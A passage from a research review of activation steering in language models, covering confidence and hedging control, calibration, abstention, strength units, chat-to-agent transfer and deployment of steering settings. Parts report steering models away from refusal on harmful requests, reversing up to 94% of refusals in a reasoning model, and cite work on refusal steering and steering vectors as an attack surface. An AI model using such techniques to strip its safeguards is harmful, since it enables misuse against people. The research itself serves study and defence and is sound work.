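| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4 → 22.3 | 32.4 → 25.7 | 48.5 → 46.4 | 19.1 → 27.9 |
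| Mistral 7B | 46.9 → 29.1 | 46.9 → 35.4 | 45.3 → 43.4 | 7.8 → 21.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.1 → 34.6 | 48.1 → 43.1 | 35.7 → 34.9 | 16.2 → 22.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.7 → 23.5 | 29.7 → 27.0 | 64.1 → 62.9 | 6.1 → 10.1 |

Confident wrong answers fell in every model, but much of the improvement came from answering less. On Llama 3.1 8B, they fell by 10.1 percentage points. About 6.7 points came from fewer wrong answers of any kind, and only 3.4 from adding hedges to answers that were still wrong. Correct answers also fell by 2.1 points. On Qwen, added hedges contributed more to the drop (8.5 points) than fewer wrong answers did (5.0 points). Whether the method mainly causes abstention or mainly changes the wording can therefore depend on the model.

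The added doubt at least fell mainly on incorrect responses. On Llama 3.1 8B, the average hedging score rose from 0.49 to 0.61 for incorrect responses and only from 0.17 to 0.20 for correct ones. Some of the remaining errors came from the entropy measure. When the researchers asked which horse won the 2013 Grand National, Llama's sampled answers named the right horse but disagreed about details such as the jockey and the finishing time. The software treated these answers as having different meanings, which gave an entropy of 1.83, and the steered model declined to answer.

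When the researchers used random vectors instead, confident wrong answers on Llama 3.1 8B still fell from 32.4% to 28.0% on average, more than 40% of the full improvement. Some of the benefit therefore seems to come from disturbing the model whenever the detector raises an alarm, regardless of the vector's direction.

The method also takes a lot of computation, because it needs ten samples per question and a second model to compare their meanings. When the researchers instead predicted both uncertainties from the activations at the end of the question, confident wrong answers fell only to 26.8%.

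### Steering a stated number

Confidence is easier to grade when stated as a number than in words because the scale is explicit. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, asked models to rate from 0 to 100 how confident they were that they could solve a problem, without solving it. They used 11 versions of the prompt, some urging caution and others self-assurance. For each question, they subtracted the average activation for ratings below 25 from the average for ratings above 75, then averaged these differences over all questions to get a vector. Comparing ratings of the same question keeps its difficulty and topic out of the vector.

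They rescaled the vector to the average length of an activation at the chosen layer, so a strength of 0.75 adds a vector three-quarters as long as the average activation. The table shows average stated confidence, in percent, for one base model and three instruction-tuned models. The base model was trained only to predict text, while the instruction-tuned models were trained further to follow instructions. The base model rated problems from MATH, a dataset of competition mathematics. The vectors for the instruction-tuned models came from their base versions.

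| α | Llama 3.1 8B base | Llama 3.1 8B tuned | Qwen 2.5 7B tuned | Mistral 7B tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.75 | 18.2 | 11.4 | 38.6 | 37.6 |
| −0.50 | 29.3 | 39.2 | 75.5 | 46.7 |
| −0.25 | 37.4 | 85.8 | 86.5 | 50.0 |
| 0 | 45.3 | 87.8 | 88.4 | 63.2 |
| 0.25 | 55.1 | 92.3 | 90.3 | 80.5 |
| 0.50 | 71.4 | 94.4 | 94.1 | 86.6 |
| 0.75 | 85.8 | 95.8 | 98.6 | 90.2 |

Steering comes close to giving usable graded control over the base Llama model, whose stated confidence rises 8 to 16 points with each step in strength. Miao and Ungar describe the curves of all three base models as approximately linear, but that description fits Llama better than the other two. On the same problems, base Mistral's confidence stayed at 64.7% between strengths of 0 and 0.25 and then jumped by 24 points. On TruthfulQA, base Qwen's confidence moved only from 53% to 64% over the whole range of strengths.

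Confidence is much harder to set in the tuned Llama model. Its average rises by 47 points between −0.50 and −0.25, then by only 10 over the rest of the range. This is partly because the unsteered model is already at 88%, near the flat top of an S-curve. The curve's shape doesn't fully explain the uneven steps, because they remain uneven on the log-odds scale, where an ideal S-curve is a straight line. The log-odds rise by 2.2 between −0.50 and −0.25 and by only 0.2 in the next step.

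As with refusal rates, a smooth average may hide jumps in individual answers. An average of 39% could come from ratings near 39 or from a mix of ratings such as 90 and 5. Miao and Ungar mention that models' ratings tend to cluster near the top of the scale, which makes such a mix plausible for tuned models.

A confidence vector can work without changing the wording of an answer. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) showed Gemma 3 27B its own short trivia answers and asked it to choose one of several confidence labels. They checked that none of the answers contained words such as "maybe" or "probably", so their vector could not simply represent hedging. Adding the vector raised or lowered the model's stated confidence.

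Steering worked at the token immediately after the answer, at layers 21 to 25, but had no effect one token later. It worked again at the last token of the prompt, at layers 30 to 35. Kumaran and colleagues infer that the model evaluates its answer as soon as the answer is complete and retrieves that evaluation when prompted for it.

### Why stated confidence can miss the truth

A model's stated confidence could in principle reflect its accuracy if its activations contain information about that accuracy. To look for this information, Miao and Ungar had the base version of Qwen 2.5 7B attempt each problem 50 times and recorded the share of correct answers. They then trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, to predict this share before the model began its answer. The predictions correlated with actual accuracy at r = 0.80.

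A second probe predicted stated confidence. Its weights had a cosine similarity below 0.04 with those of the first probe at every layer, so the two directions are almost at right angles. In a simplified activation with two coordinates, (0.3, 0.9), the first could represent a 30% chance of being right and the second a stated confidence of 90%. Adding a vector along the second axis can lower the stated confidence to 30% without changing the first coordinate. Steering can therefore make stated confidence match the chance of being right, but only if something outside the model reads the first coordinate and chooses the vector to add.

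Low cosine similarity is weak evidence of separation by itself, because random directions are also nearly at right angles. A stricter test supports the separation. After removing ten directions that predict accuracy from the activations, the researchers could still predict stated confidence 96% to 99% as well as before. The two sets of directions are still somewhat related, with correlations of up to 0.40 between their most closely related combinations.

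Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, found a similar separation by editing a model's answers. They had Qwen 2.5 3B answer questions and then rate its confidence in each answer. They selected cases where the answer was wrong and replacing it with the correct one sharply lowered the model's preference for high ratings. In these cases, replacing it with a different wrong answer lowered that preference almost as much, so confidence seems to have depended on whether the answer was the model's own rather than whether it was right.

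The relationship between the contrast vectors for confidence and accuracy also depends on the prompt. When Miao and Ungar had Qwen rate a problem without solving it, the vectors had a cosine similarity of up to 0.26. When one prompt asked for both a rating and a solution, the similarity fell as low as −0.63, and steering the rating made the solutions less accurate. Miao and Ungar therefore steered the rating in a separate run, which left the solutions unchanged.

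### Inverting the dose-response curve

To reach a chosen confidence, a developer has to read the dose-response curve in reverse, from the confidence to the strength that produces it. Miao and Ungar's method has two stages:

1. Estimate accuracy. The probe reads the activation at the end of the question, and a correction fitted on separate questions turns its output into a target confidence.
2. Steer to the target. The researchers measure average stated confidence at strengths from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.1, draw a smooth rising curve through the points, and read off the strength that corresponds to the target.

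The points for the base Llama model show how the second stage works. Suppose the probe estimates a 60% chance of solving a problem. On the measured curve, α = 0.25 gives 55.1% and α = 0.50 gives 71.4%. With a straight line between these points,

α = 0.25 + 0.25 × (60 − 55.1)/(71.4 − 55.1) ≈ 0.33

For a harder problem with a target of 30%, the same calculation gives α ≈ −0.48, which steers the model towards doubt rather than towards confidence as in the first problem.

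A strength chosen by inverting the curve is only as accurate as the curve itself. For the tuned Llama model, a target of 60% falls between the measured values of 39.2% and 85.8%, and interpolating gives α ≈ −0.39. An error of 0.05 in the strength would then shift the average confidence by 9 points, compared with 3 points for the base model. Where the curve is flat, many strengths correspond to the same target, so a small measurement error can lead to a very different choice. Base Mistral's confidence, for example, did not change between strengths of 0 and 0.25.

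Expected calibration error measures how well the method works. Software sorts answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages these differences, giving more weight to fuller bins:

ECE = Σ (n_b/N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. The table gives results for the three base models on MATH, in percentage points. It also shows the average gap between confidence and accuracy on individual questions.

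| Model | Calibration error | Average gap per question |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.9 → 3.7 | 20.2 → 10.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 35.1 → 3.3 | 40.0 → 9.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 36.0 → 10.7 | 36.9 → 11.8 |

These are large improvements. SteerConf, which combines ratings from cautious and confident prompts, left errors of 46.3, 24.3 and 19.5 points, and on Llama this was worse than doing nothing. Even with steering, confidence was about 10 points off on a typical question. The calibration error can be much smaller than that because overconfidence on one question cancels underconfidence on another in the same bin.

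Miao and Ungar also averaged 50 ratings for each question, so the results do not show how close a single rating comes to the target. The inverted curve averages over many questions, and the same steering strength may produce different ratings on different questions.

The model may not need steering here, because the probe has already estimated the accuracy and an application could display that estimate next to the answer. Making the model repeat the number adds computation and error. Steering would be more useful if it made the answer's wording express the right amount of doubt, which this experiment did not test.

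### More doubt is not better calibration

Language models tend to be overconfident, and one possible remedy is to push every answer towards doubt by the same amount. An invented example shows what this can achieve. Half of the questions are easy and half are hard, and the model answers 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones correctly, so its overall accuracy is 60%. The Brier score in the last column is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better in both columns.

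| Stated confidence | Calibration error (points) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 85% for every question | 25 | 0.30 |
| 60% for every question | 0 | 0.24 |
| 40% for every question | 20 | 0.28 |
| 90% for easy questions, 30% for hard ones | 0 | 0.15 |

Lowering confidence to 60% removes the calibration error, but lowering it further makes the model underconfident and the error returns. Even at the best uniform setting, a user cannot tell which answers to trust. Unlike the calibration error, the Brier score reflects this loss of information.

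Zhao and colleagues observed the same fall and rise in two 3-billion-parameter models. They identified the ten attention heads and feed-forward blocks that contributed most to inflated confidence. At each one, they subtracted a vector computed from the difference between prompts with the model's own wrong answer and the same prompts with the correct answer. The table gives the calibration error in percentage points on three sets of questions.

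| α | Qwen 2.5 3B, PopQA | Qwen 2.5 3B, NQ-Open | Llama 3.2 3B, PopQA | Llama 3.2 3B, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.2 | 55.1 | 57.0 | 17.1 |
| 0.3 | 24.5 | 29.5 | 33.8 | 11.2 |
| 0.4 | 16.6 | 20.1 | 19.6 | 10.4 |
| 0.5 | 11.1 | 14.1 | 6.3 | 9.5 |
| 0.6 | 14.5 | 10.3 | 2.0 | 8.7 |
| 0.7 | 16.7 | 14.2 | 2.7 | 7.9 |
| 0.8 | 17.0 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 7.4 |

The error was lowest at a strength of 0.5 or 0.6 in five of the six combinations of model and question set. In the sixth, Llama on MMLU, the error was still falling at 0.8. A strength chosen using one kind of question may therefore be too weak or too strong for another.

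Llama's results on PopQA show the same loss of information as the invented example. When the steering strength increased from 0.5 to 0.6, its calibration error fell from 6.3 to 2.0 points, but its Brier score worsened from 0.146 to 0.161. Its average confidence became more accurate, while its ratings became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. A developer who tuned the strength on calibration error alone would choose 0.6 over 0.5 and get less informative ratings.

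Simpler methods can calibrate stated confidence at least as well as steering. Platt scaling uses answers already marked right or wrong to fit an S-shaped curve that converts stated confidence into a probability. In all four comparisons that Zhao and colleagues report, it left a smaller error than the best steering strength. For Qwen on NQ-Open, the error was 1.6 points with Platt scaling and 10.3 with steering. The researchers present their steering mainly as evidence about how overconfidence arises, not as a better calibration method.

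### How confidence affects abstention

Steering a model's confidence can also change how often it answers. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave Gemma 3 27B factual questions with four possible answers and a fifth option to abstain. They built a steering vector from 25 questions the model answered with high confidence and 25 it answered with low confidence, all correctly. The vectors they added during steering were at most 6% as long as a typical activation.

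Without steering, the model abstained on 28.2% of questions. Abstention rose to 66.5% under the strongest steering towards low confidence and fell to 7.0% under the strongest steering towards high confidence. Between these extremes, the rate changed almost linearly with steering strength (r = −0.99). Steering therefore gives good graded control over how often the model abstains, although the model still either answers or abstains on each question.

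Roughly half of the extra answers were wrong. From the low-confidence extreme to the high-confidence one, correct answers per 100 questions rose from about 20 to 50 and wrong ones from about 14 to 43, so accuracy on the questions the model answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%. Whether that error rate is acceptable depends on the use, since a wrong answer does little harm in a quiz but may do a lot in medicine.

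The vector might represent willingness to answer as well as confidence, because the researchers selected its examples by how far the model's confidence in its best answer exceeded its confidence in the option to abstain. In a statistical breakdown, 67% of the effect came from confidence shifting between the answers and the option to abstain, and 26% came from a change in how readily the model abstained at a given level of confidence.

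Instructions can vary abstention without access to activations. Kumaran and colleagues told GPT-4o to abstain whenever its confidence fell below a stated threshold, and abstention rose as they raised the threshold. However, the model did not apply the threshold literally. On questions where its measured confidence was 80%, it already abstained about half the time at a threshold of 46%. The same instruction barely affected Gemma 3 27B at low thresholds, so the team tested 20 rewordings to find one that worked well.

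A model's stated confidence may predict whether it will give an answer better than it predicts whether the answer is correct. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested eight models, which answered questions, rated their confidence and later decided whether to show each answer to a user or replace it with "I don't know". The study scored predictions by how often confidence ranked a pair of answers correctly, where guessing gives 0.50. On average, the score was 0.16 higher for predicting the later decision than for predicting correctness.

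Activations showed the same pattern. Just after Gemma 4 31B had answered, and before it had seen the option to abstain, one probe scored 0.94 at predicting whether it would later abstain, while another scored only 0.66 at predicting whether the answer was correct. The two probes' directions had a cosine similarity of −0.01. Kumaran also isolated the part of a stated-confidence vector that did not overlap with a vector for the model's token probabilities. Steering with this part towards low confidence increased abstention, while steering towards high confidence had less effect, perhaps because the model rarely abstained to begin with.

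Along the direction for the decision, most answers fell into two well-separated groups rather than on a smooth scale. The smaller group contained 15.7% of answers, close to the 15.3% on which the model later abstained. Training the probe to separate these two outcomes may have sharpened the division, but the result suggests that the abstention rate, like the refusal rate, can rise evenly because the model switches at different steering strengths on different questions.

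### Why hedging may be easier to grade than refusal

A model can express doubt in degrees. It can rate its confidence at 40, 50 or 60, or qualify an answer with "almost certainly", "probably" or "possibly", and still give the user the information. It can also partly answer a harmful request, but that requires judging which details to leave out. Hedging can stay gradual as long as the model keeps answering. Once it starts to abstain, the outcome is again binary, because it either answers or doesn't. The reason for abstaining also matters, since Itai and colleagues found separate but overlapping directions for ambiguity, missing knowledge and safety.

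Researchers can also measure how confident a model should be. If it solves a problem in 30 of 50 attempts, a confidence of 60% is right and 90% is too high, so a developer can check each steering setting against the success rate and correct it. No comparable count shows how cautious a model should be about lock-picking, because that depends on how people weigh usefulness against harm. Even if steering could adjust caution perfectly smoothly, developers would still have to decide how much to use.

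Calibration is a usable target only where answers can be marked right or wrong, which excludes advice, predictions about distant events and most long texts. When a model hedges in words, calibration also depends on how readers interpret the wording, and two readers may take "probably" to mean different things. A general setting for more or less hedging would conflict with this target, because moving a well-calibrated model in either direction makes its calibration worse. A company that wants an assistant to be more careful about facts could instead keep the assistant's confidence calibrated and raise the level of confidence required before it answers.

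So far, researchers have inverted the curve relating steering strength to output only for numerical ratings, as Miao and Ungar did. Ji and colleagues set the steering strength equal to the difference between measured uncertainty and hedging, without first measuring how much hedging each strength produces. A developer could measure that curve with their judge model, then invert it to find the strength that produces a chosen level of hedging. To control wording alone, the developer would have to exclude declined answers, which the current scale counts as maximum hedging.

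## Whether a setting keeps its meaning across models, reasoning and agent tasks

A dose-response curve holds for the model, layer and prompts on which a developer measured it. Elsewhere, the same steering strength can have a much larger or smaller effect. Expressing strength relative to the size of the activations removes most of the difference between models. The effect also varies by prompt, and in one set of tests steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of prompts. The strength needed for half the effect was higher in agent tasks than in chat for one model, but roughly a third to two-thirds lower for three others. In a reasoning model, the effect depended heavily on whether steering also shaped the written reasoning.

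### The units of steering strength

Joad and colleagues used a strength of 100 on Gemma 2 9B and 2.5 on Llama 3 8B. Activation length probably explains much of this forty-fold difference, since both strengths multiplied vectors of length one. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports average activation lengths at the steered layer of about 1,577 for a Qwen model, 772 for a Gemma model and 35 for a Llama model. An added vector of length 10 is more than a quarter as long as an average activation in that Llama model but less than 1% as long as one in the Qwen model.

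Activation length also changes between layers of the same model. In a 2-billion-parameter model tested in *Look Before You Steer* (2026), it rose from about 75 at layer 22 to about 188 at layer 24. The same list of strengths was therefore about 2.5 times too forceful at layer 24, where the text became incoherent.

The usual remedy, which Miao and Ungar applied to stated confidence, is to express the push as a fraction of a typical activation. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, defines this relative strength as

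η = |α| · ‖v‖ / r

where ‖v‖ is the length of the steering vector and r is the average length of unsteered activations at that layer.

Comparing models at the same raw steering strength can produce a false trend. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, steered Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters towards concepts such as Paris. With a fixed raw strength, larger models seemed easier to steer. But that strength equalled between 12% and 27% of an activation's length, depending on the model, with no clear relation to model size. When they used relative strengths and chose the layer and strength using separate concepts, they found no significant trend, although they could not rule out a moderate one.

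However, using relative strength did not make one setting work for every model. At a fixed relative strength and depth, the share of concepts that passed the researchers' steering tests varied erratically between 25% and 88% across the five model sizes. When the researchers chose the layer and strength separately for each model, the share ranged from 71% to 100%.

The developer also has to decide which activations to average. In the Qwen model with an average activation length of 1,577, that average came from prompt tokens, while answer tokens averaged about 840. A push of 1,000 is therefore 63% of the average length for prompt tokens but 119% for answer tokens. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, avoid this mismatch by scaling the push to each token's activation length.

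Steering strength can also be measured relative to the distance between the average activations with and without the behaviour, as in standardized steering. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of a model that processes images and text, uses this distance, which was 33 to 59 in that model, compared with an average activation length of 244 to 391. It does not use activation length because steering by one unit of that length would have moved activations about seven times as far as any contrast in the data, and the output would have broken down.

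No unit of steering strength guarantees that equal strengths have equal effects across models. In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, Lucas Pinto measured the midpoint of several refusal curves, which is the strength that produces half of the full effect. Across six curves from five models, the largest midpoint was 479 times the smallest. Dividing each midpoint by the model's activation length reduced this ratio to 22. The scaling had seemed to work before he added Gemma 3 12B, when the scaled ratio was only 2.7.

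### Prompts that move the wrong way

Early steering studies mostly reported averages over many prompts. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) looked at each prompt separately. The researchers steered Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, using 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about a model's attitudes and personality. For each question, they subtracted the score of the opposite answer from the score of the answer that showed the target behaviour, then measured how steeply this difference rose with strength.

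Every behaviour had some questions with a negative slope, meaning steering favoured the opposite answer. In several sets, almost half the questions did. An average can hide these questions. If 67 of 100 prompts rise by 3 points and the other 33 fall by 2, the average still rises by 1.35 points.

Some of the variation was unrelated to the behaviour. Models were easier to steer when the target answer had a particular letter, and that letter differed between sets. The data used to build the vectors already had balanced letters, so balancing alone does not remove this bias.

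Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, repeated the test on Llama 2 7B with 36 of these question sets. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of all questions, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across individual sets. The vectors they built from seven prompt formats often pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, but no format was clearly more reliable than the others.

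Two geometric properties of the examples' activations were a better guide to reliability, and a developer can check both before steering. Steering worked more reliably when the activation differences from separate pairs of examples pointed the same way. For example, if two pairs give the differences (4, 1) and (−3, 1), their average is (0.5, 1). This average points slightly away from the second difference, so adding it would push the second example away from the behaviour. Steering was also more reliable when activations with and without the behaviour overlapped little along the steering vector.

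Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, concludes that steering vectors are unreliable when a straight line poorly approximates how the model represents a behaviour. In that case, more examples would make the average more precise without making it suit every prompt.

These figures may not apply to refusal. The questions tested stated attitudes rather than responses to real requests, and scores can shift without changing the chosen answer. The figures still show why a developer should record the share of prompts whose scores move the wrong way as well as the average shift.

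### Predicting which strengths will work

The useful range of strengths also varies. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) generated 1.4 million steered answers with three models of 1.7 to 3 billion parameters. They combined 150 concepts with 50 prompts and used up to 45 strengths. A judge model labelled an answer as under-steered if the concept was missing, over-steered if it no longer addressed the prompt coherently, and successful otherwise.

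As steering strength increased, the success rate rose and then fell. For some concepts, answers went from under-steered to over-steered within a small range of strengths, while others succeeded over a wide range. Prompts made less difference than concepts. Over all strengths, including those far too weak or too strong, only 11% to 23% of answers were successful. Giving an explicit warning, which is a form of caution, was one of 50 concepts about how an answer is conducted. Success rates for that group were 13% to 30%.

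The team then tried to predict the outcome from the start of an answer. For up to the first six tokens, they compared the steered activations with those from an unsteered run on the same text, and trained a classifier on the differences. For difference-in-means vectors, the classifier's macro-F1 score was about 0.8 on familiar concepts and 0.72 on new ones. This score gives the three outcomes equal weight and has a maximum of 1. The classifier correctly classified at least 87% of over-steered answers but misclassified 20% to 37% of successful ones as under-steered.

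This reduces the computation needed to find a strength that works for a given prompt. The software ranks the strengths by predicted success, generates full answers for the most promising ones and stops when the judge approves one. With up to 20 attempts, this search reached about 98% of the success rate of an exhaustive search while generating about 11% as many tokens. The labels only record whether the concept is present, so a developer who wants a mild warning rather than a stern one would need a classifier trained on graded scores.

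Some tests can predict how well steering will work without generating steered text. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) describes one that converts activations at intermediate layers directly into token scores and checks whether the target token already ranks first. Across five models, its results correlated at 0.86 to 0.91 with how steerable different concepts were.

### Potency and efficacy

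Steering may have a smaller effect in a new setting because its potency or its efficacy is lower. These terms come from pharmacology, where potency is how little of a drug is needed for a given effect and efficacy is how large the effect can get. In steering, a lower midpoint means higher potency, and a higher plateau means higher efficacy.

A simple dose-response formula shows why the distinction matters:

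E(α) = E_max / (1 + (m/α)²)

E is the rise in the refusal rate, E_max is its plateau and m is the midpoint. In this invented example, the chat curve has a plateau of 80 percentage points and a midpoint of 4. One agent needs twice the strength, so its midpoint is 8. The other agent has the same midpoint as chat but a plateau of 32 points.

| α | Chat | Agent with lower potency | Agent with lower efficacy |
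|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | 16 | 16 |
| 8 | 64 | 40 | 26 |
| 16 | 75 | 64 | 30 |

At α = 4, steering has 40% of its chat effect in both agents. Doubling the strength gives the first agent the 40-point rise seen in chat, but no strength produces that rise in the second. The agents therefore need different remedies, but a developer who tested only α = 4 could not tell them apart.

The ratio to the chat effect also depends on the strength at which the developer measures it. For the first agent, it rises from 0.40 to 0.63 to 0.85 across the three strengths. A single ratio can describe an agent only if the agent and chat curves are proportional, as they are for the second agent.

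### From chat to agent tasks

Developers usually calibrate steering on single chat messages, but they increasingly run models as agents, which repeatedly write out a step, call a tool and read the result. Pinto compared chat and agent use on six models, giving each model the same 200 instructions in both and steering either towards or away from refusal. The agents used harmless dummy tools. The table shows the six curves that met his standard for a reliable midpoint.

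| Model and direction of steering | Chat midpoint | Agent midpoint | Agent as % of chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, more refusal | 4.8 | 5.9 | 121 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, more refusal | 17.8 | 17.5 | 99 |
| OLMo 2 7B, less refusal | 17.9 | 12.4 | 69 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, more refusal | 33.0 | 20.6 | 63 |
| Gemma 3 12B, more refusal | 2,320 | 1,434 | 62 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, less refusal | 17.0 | 6.2 | 36 |

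The 95% confidence interval for the shift excludes zero for every curve except that of the small Qwen model. If a developer set each model to half the full effect in chat, Qwen 2.5 7B would refuse much more as an agent than in chat, and Llama would refuse less.

The ratio of effects would not have shown this. Pinto calculated it for five of the curves, and for each one it was below 1 at some strengths and above 1 at others. For Llama it ranged from 0.07 to 1.11. At one strength Llama's ratio was 1.00, and at another Qwen 2.5 7B's was 1.04, so steering seemed to carry over almost unchanged in both models, even though their midpoints had moved in opposite directions.

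Efficacy, the most that steering can achieve, is harder to assess. The fitted plateaus in chat and agent tasks differed by at most 1.3 percentage points, but Pinto does not conclude that efficacy is the same in both, because steering that removes refusals plateaus when almost none are left, however many there were at the start.

The evidence that some models need more strength as agents comes only from Llama. When Pinto excluded the highest strengths, where readings are less reliable, Llama's interval no longer excluded zero (−0.03 to 1.59). The chat prompt also included an instruction encouraging compliance, which the agent prompt lacked, so the agent format may not be the only cause of the shifts.

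The fit went wrong on one OLMo curve, which he left out. The agent's refusal rate rose almost to its maximum, then collapsed as the text became incoherent. The fitted curve put the agent's midpoint 20 units above the chat midpoint, but the measured points crossed the halfway level about 4 units below the chat midpoint.

Scaling by activation length would not have corrected the shifts. Activations were 9% to 14% shorter in agent tasks, so the same α changed them proportionally more. That should have lowered the midpoint slightly in every model, but Llama's midpoint rose and one of Qwen's fell by 64%.

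Pinto also failed to predict the shifts. Before testing Gemma, he registered a forecast that it would need stronger steering as an agent, but it needed weaker steering. The layer test from *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, which was designed for another purpose, predicted the shifts far less accurately than assuming that every model shifts by the average amount. For now, a developer has to measure the curve in the agent setting.

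### Steering a model that reasons in writing

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer, and this text becomes part of the context for the answer. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) tested how the chain of thought interacts with steering. They steered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B away from refusal on 100 harmful requests, all of which it refused without steering.

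| Chain of thought | Steering | Refusals reversed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original, kept fixed | Yes | 39–43 |
| None | Yes | 70 |
| Written anew under steering | Yes | 94 |
| Written anew under steering, then reused | No | 48 |

The original reasoning partly counteracted the steering, since steering reversed far more refusals when that reasoning was absent. Reasoning written under steering reversed 48% of refusals even with the steering switched off. If this reused reasoning and the steering acted independently, their rates of 48% and 39% would combine to about 68%. Together they reversed 94%, which suggests that they reinforce each other.

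A developer who gives a steering strength for a reasoning model therefore also needs to specify whether it applies to the reasoning, the answer or both. Otherwise, the same strength could seem weak in one product and strong in another. This evidence comes from one fairly small model, and the researchers steered only away from refusal. They did not test whether reasoning also weakens the effect of steering towards more caution.

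In the study's 50 hand-labelled answers, a search for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" detected only 36% of the model's refusals, while a safety classifier detected 84%. A curve based on stock phrases would have missed most refusals, so a scoring method that works for chat models needs checking before a developer uses it on reasoning models.

### What a calibrated setting would require

A developer who wants labelled levels of caution first needs to measure complete curves for refusal, over-refusal, caution within answers and coherence at the same steering strengths. Pinto requires at least five strengths that span a factor of four and lie on both sides of the midpoint. Few existing measurements meet this standard. Only one of the 25 pairs of chat and agent curves in the data from his earlier study did. Five points are enough to locate a midpoint, but a graded setting needs more points where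 the curve is steep.

The prompts used to choose a strength cannot also show how well it works. Raj tested this on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and seven behaviours, including refusal. He chose each strength to maximise the behaviour while keeping losses on three tests of knowledge and reasoning within a budget, then froze it and measured it on new questions. The gains in behaviour carried over well, with a rank correlation of 0.945. Keeping within the budget was harder:

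| Permitted loss (percentage points) | Settings that passed on new questions (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 37.5 |
| 3 | 72.7 |
| 5 | 76.8 |

To pass, a setting had to produce a reliable gain in behaviour and keep the lower end of the 95% interval for each ability test within the budget. Some failures at the strictest budget may therefore reflect noise. If steering makes 2% of 1,500 answers wrong and corrects another 2%, there is no net loss, but the interval still extends down to about −1 point. Some settings that passed also damaged abilities outside the three tests, so developers should also test the tasks that matter for their product.

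For a caution setting, the test prompts should include ordinary traffic, harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and jailbreaks. If the product is an agent, they should be full agent tasks. The developer can estimate error bars by repeatedly resampling the prompts and refitting the curve, as Pinto did 10,000 times. The number of prompts limits how many levels the setting can have. Near a refusal rate of 50%, the 95% interval is about ±10 percentage points with 91 prompts (the size of Raj's refusal test set), ±7 with 200 and ±3 with 1,000. With only 91 prompts, levels ten points apart would be hard to distinguish.

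Developers need to remeasure the curve whenever they change the model, vector or layer, or start or stop steering the reasoning. A new system prompt can matter too. Tan and colleagues found that vectors carried over less well to prompts under which the unsteered model behaved differently. After a small change, a developer could first retest the chosen strength and the next one on either side, then remeasure the full curve only if a rate falls outside its old interval. If only the judge model changes, the developer can rescore the saved answers.

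## Whether deployed systems should expose steering settings

Companies have so far offered steering of hosted models mainly as an experiment. Anthropic opened it to selected testers in 2024, and Goodfire had deprecated its steering service by February 2026. Developers who want a hosted model to be more or less cautious still rely mostly on instructions. In two audits from 2026, steering for harmless purposes made models easier to misuse. The evidence supports companies calibrating refusal internally and perhaps offering a few well-tested presets, but not an unrestricted slider. Hedging is less dangerous to adjust, although a setting that simply adds doubt can mislead users about how reliable the answers are.

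### What companies have offered

In 2024, Anthropic invited developers to apply for its Beta Steering API, an interface for adjusting some internal features of its Claude models. Anthropic prohibited testers from using it in production systems or customer-facing apps, to cause harm, or to bypass Claude's ethical training. It could monitor what testers did, revoke their access, and change or end the programme at any time.

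Goodfire, an interpretability company, offered a hosted API called Ember that let developers steer open models such as Llama 3.3 70B using features found by sparse autoencoders. The company described Ember as the first hosted interface of its kind and named Rakuten and Apollo Research among its users. Goodfire has since deprecated the API and its demo, according to a notice added in February 2026 to *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering*. The notice gives no reason, so it isn't evidence that steering failed technically.

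*AI Steerability 360* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes IBM's open-source Python library, which developers run themselves. They can intervene in four places: the prompt, the model's weights or architecture, its activations and attention, and the process that picks output tokens. They can also combine methods from all four and compare them on the same task, which makes it easier to check whether steering does better than a carefully worded prompt.

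Other recent offerings are also closer to research tools than to settings in a commercial assistant. ZenML's *Building an Interpretability Playground with Activation Steering* describes Ramp's Steer, a demonstration that runs on rented cloud processors. Guide Labs designed Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, to let developers add or remove concepts while it writes. In *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) tested 100 concepts on 20 prompts each. Steering raised the average concept score from 0.015 to 0.783 and lowered the quality score by 16%. Steerling is a base model without instruction training, and the test did not measure refusal.

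Steering is most widely available for models that people run on their own computers. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (2026) lists ready-made vectors on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, Python libraries for making new ones, and an option in the popular program llama.cpp that applies a downloaded vector. *Refusal Steering Creates Capable and Dangerous Agents* (2026) confirms that people who hold a model's weights can already alter its refusals. The decision about whether to expose steering settings therefore concerns hosted models.

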